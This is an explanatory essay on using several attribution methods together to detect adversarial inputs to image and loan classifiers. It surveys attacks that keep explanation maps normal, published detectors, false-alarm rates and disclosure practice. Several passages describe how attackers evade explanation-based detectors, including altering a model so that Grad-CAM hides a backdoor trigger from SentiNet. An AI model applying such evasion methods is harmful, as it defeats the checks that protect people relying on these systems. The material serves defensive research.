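Changing one or two members raises the spread more than fourfold, but changing all three makes the maps agree more closely than before the attack. The alarm works against attacks that transfer poorly, but an attacker can avoid it by changing all the members together. It can also miss an altered model, as in the earlier loan example, where the spread did not change.

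### Catching inputs that fool the classifier

Zhang and colleagues had explanation-preserving attacks in mind when they proposed using several methods. Their own attack searches for an image that minimizes

prediction loss + λ × map loss,

with a limit on how much the image may change. The prediction loss is small when the network is confident in the attacker's label, and the map loss is small when the map matches the attacker's target, usually the clean image's map. The attacker has a wide choice of targets. When Zhang and colleagues used a randomly placed patch as the target, at least 99% of the images still fooled the network, and the maps ended up closer to the patch than to the clean maps for all four methods they attacked.

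They attribute this to what each method leaves out. The plain gradient depends only on the slope of the output. CAM uses the network's internal grids but doesn't measure how the output responds to changes in the image. MASK measures that response but doesn't use the internal grids. RTS relies partly on a second network, which may behave differently from the classifier.

They therefore suggested running several complementary methods. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a malignant mole so that the network labels it benign, while the CAM map still highlights the mole. A MASK map of the same photograph might highlight the skin beside the mole. A doctor who sees only the CAM map has no reason to be suspicious, but one who sees both maps might order a second examination.

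Zhang and colleagues named two difficulties with this defense. Different methods can produce different maps even without an attack, so it is hard to decide which differences indicate one. An attacker can also add a map loss for every method to the objective and search for an image that satisfies them all.

Their transfer results don't resolve the first difficulty. They measured how far each map moved from the clean image's map, but a defender receives only the altered image. A working detector must compare the map with something else, such as the other members' maps or typical maps for the predicted class.

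### How much disagreement is normal

Researchers use the term "disagreement problem" for differences between methods on ordinary inputs. Some are legitimate, such as the difference between the two correct scores for the applicant whose income was far above the model's limit.

The amount of disagreement also depends heavily on how one measures it. The maps (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10) and (0.35, 0.40, 0.10, 0.15) agree completely on which two features are in the top two, and fairly well by correlation, which is 0.92. By exact rank they don't agree at all, because no feature has the same rank in both.

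A defender has to measure normal disagreement between methods on their own data, using the same attribution methods and scaling as the final system. A separate threshold for each predicted class helps, since some classes may be harder to explain. The defender should also compare the share of flagged inputs across groups of people. A threshold that flags 5% of all loan applicants could flag 15% of a small group whose applications are unlike most of the model's training data, and those applicants would then face extra checks or delays.

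### Detectors that researchers have built

Several detectors use only one attribution method. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) trains a separate network for each class to reconstruct the maps of normal inputs, and treats an input as suspicious if its map is reconstructed poorly. *ML-LOO* (2019) uses statistics of "feature disagreement", its term for variation among the scores within one map rather than disagreement between methods.

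Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ExAD*, combined several explanation techniques in one detector, as Zhang and colleagues had suggested. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, had already built a similar system. It computes four maps for the predicted class, using the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP. For each map, a small network classifies the input as clean or as one of two broad types of attack. A fifth network takes the image itself as input. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then combines the five outputs.

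They report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, for an attacker who knows the classifier's weights but not that a detector exists:

| Attack | All five networks | Guided Backpropagation alone | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
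| DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| DDN | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

PGD limits the largest change to any pixel, while the other three attacks keep the total change small. The maps help most against those three. The ensemble is often slightly worse than the best single network, but it is good against every attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. When the attacker built the images on a substitute classifier, the ensemble's AUC against those three attacks fell to about 0.8.

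The random forest learns from examples of attacked images and doesn't measure disagreement directly. A simple threshold on the spread might do much worse.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the detector, targeting one of the five networks at a time. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images evaded the targeted network 63% to 98% of the time and the whole ensemble 26% to 34% of the time. Only about a tenth of the images that evaded the ensemble also fooled the classifier.

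This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the attack Zhang and colleagues warned about, which would target the classifier and all the maps together. Wang and colleagues relied on the random forest having no gradient for an attacker to follow. They also left LRP out of these attacks because they couldn't compute the necessary second derivatives. Dombrowski and colleagues had already avoided a similar obstacle by using softplus, and Tramèr and colleagues broke a majority vote by attacking a smooth approximation of it.

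The choice of maps matters too. *PASA* (2024), a detector that uses Integrated Gradients, found that Integrated Gradients resisted attacks designed to evade detection. It cites Vardhan and colleagues for a similar result and for the finding that an attacker can fool a detector by forging normal-looking LRP and Guided Backpropagation maps.

Zhang and colleagues partly explain why Integrated Gradients resists manipulation. If the clean image is the baseline, the scores must add up to the change in output. An attack that raises the probability of a wrong class from 0.05 to 0.95 therefore produces absolute scores that total at least 0.90. But they note that this constraint may be loose, and over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, that minimum averages only about 0.00002 per pixel. The defender also doesn't have the clean image to use as a baseline. Integrated Gradients was also easy to manipulate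 in Rieger and Hansen's prediction-preserving attacks, so a method that helps expose one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another.

Noppel shows that an attacker who knows a detector relies on explanations can evade it. The detector SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to find triggers, small patterns that activate hidden behavior in an altered model. Noppel's altered models made Grad-CAM highlight a different region, and SentiNet missed the trigger. Another of these attacks targeted three explanation methods at once. It altered the model, which is an easier way to fool many methods than finding one faint change to an image, but it still shows that Zhang and colleagues' second difficulty is real.

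### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 5% of clean inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 170 hours.

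These figures are close to what an AUC of 0.98 would give if the suspicion scores of clean and attacked inputs followed bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, a stricter threshold gives these results:

| Clean inputs flagged | Attacks caught | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 72% | 999 | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 100 | 30% |

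With an AUC of 0.80, the detector would catch only about a third of attacks while flagging 5% of clean inputs.

Adding methods can increase false alarms if a flag from any one of them triggers a warning. Four independent checks that each flag 5% of clean inputs would together flag 18.5%. Using two such checks and requiring both to flag an input would cut false alarms to 0.25%, but the checks are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual photograph may trigger all of them.

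An alarm is more useful where attacks are common or a follow-up check is easy. If 1 input in 20 is an attack, as might happen with documents already in dispute, nearly half the alarms at the 5% setting are real. For a photograph of a mole, the follow-up could be a second photograph, since an attacker who tampered with the first file may not control the next one.

### When a stable map helps the attacker

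Noppel and Wressnegger explain why no single standard of stability protects against every attacker. A defender who expects prediction-preserving attacks can require similar maps for nearby inputs with the same predicted class. This doesn't cover dual attacks, which also change the class, so the defender might require similar maps for all nearby inputs. But an explanation-preserving attack meets that requirement, because it changes the label while keeping the old map.

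The defender could instead require the map to change noticeably whenever the predicted class changes. That would expose the explanation-preserving attacker, but it would help a dual attacker who wants the map to change as much as possible.

Noppel and Wressnegger argue that any of their stability requirements helps an explanation-preserving attacker. I think this goes too far for the requirement that covers only inputs of the same class, because that requirement lets the attribution map change when the label does. In practice, however, averaging and smoothing make the map more stable whether or not the label changes. Suppose a detector raises an alarm if a map is more than 0.3 away from the typical map for its class. An attack changes the label and moves one of three maps 0.6 away from the typical map. The mean of the three maps moves by only 0.2, so it raises no alarm, but checking each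 map separately would catch the attack.

Noppel's experiments with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 provide a partial test. One form of training made the maps hard to change in attacks that keep the prediction the same. Under attacks that change the prediction but preserve the map, the same networks classified only 3% or 15% of images correctly, depending on which attack they had been trained on, and their maps barely changed. Undefended networks classified 0% correctly, so the stable maps didn't clearly make the attacker's task easier, but the networks remained almost as easy to fool. Ordinary adversarial training helped against both kinds of attack, probably because it makes the label harder to change.

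Zhang and colleagues tried the opposite of smoothing. They trained a version of RTS to change its map as much as possible when an attack fooled the classifier. Their attack could no longer keep the map looking normal, while the maps of clean images stayed almost the same.

A defender who expects both kinds of attacker can show the reader a steady combined map and run the detector on the individual maps before they are averaged or smoothed. The defender then has to test the two parts separately, using a joint attack that preserves the prediction against the combined map and one that preserves the explanation against the detector.

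### What to publish beside a combined map

Someone who receives a combined map needs enough information to reproduce it and to judge how far to trust it:

- the members and their settings, including baselines, noise levels and reference data
- the scaling, the treatment of negative scores, the combination rule and the weights used for this input
- each member's own map
- the spread, and how it compares with the spread on clean inputs
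- known failures, such as the budget at which a joint attack succeeds and any members that barely depend on the network's weights

Here is an invented record for a refused loan. Each member has a weight of one third, and the absolute scores in each member's map sum to one:

| Map | Debt | Income | Postcode | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
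| SHAP | −0.45 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| LIME | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Combined | −0.38 | +0.25 | −0.22 | +0.15 |

The spread in this example is 0.061, higher than for 97% of clean applications. An applicant who saw only the combined map would conclude that debt was the main problem and that postcode mattered less. The individual maps show that LIME gives half its total to postcode, while the other two methods give it very little. LIME may be wrong here, or the model may respond to postcode in a way that the other methods miss. A regulator would want to investigate in either case.

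The same applies to statistics that others compute from combined maps. Popoola and Sheppard's MESD alters each input slightly, measures the distance d that the combined map moves, and averages 1/(1 + d) over the alterations to get a stability score. Suppose one of two equally weighted members moves by 0.6 and the other doesn't move. The combined map moves by 0.3 and scores 0.77, while the members score 0.63 and 1. If one member is unstable mainly for one group of applicants, publishing the members' scores would make the problem easier to find. A published score also needs to come with the weights used to combine the members.

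Publishing all this also helps attackers. Pesce and Wei's attack needs only a model's predictions and explanations, and Noppel lists as an open question what else explanations reveal about a system. A bank could publish the members, weights and known failures, give each applicant the maps for their own case, and let only auditors request maps in bulk. It should still test the combination against an attacker with full access, because an employee or a leak could reveal what the bank withholds.
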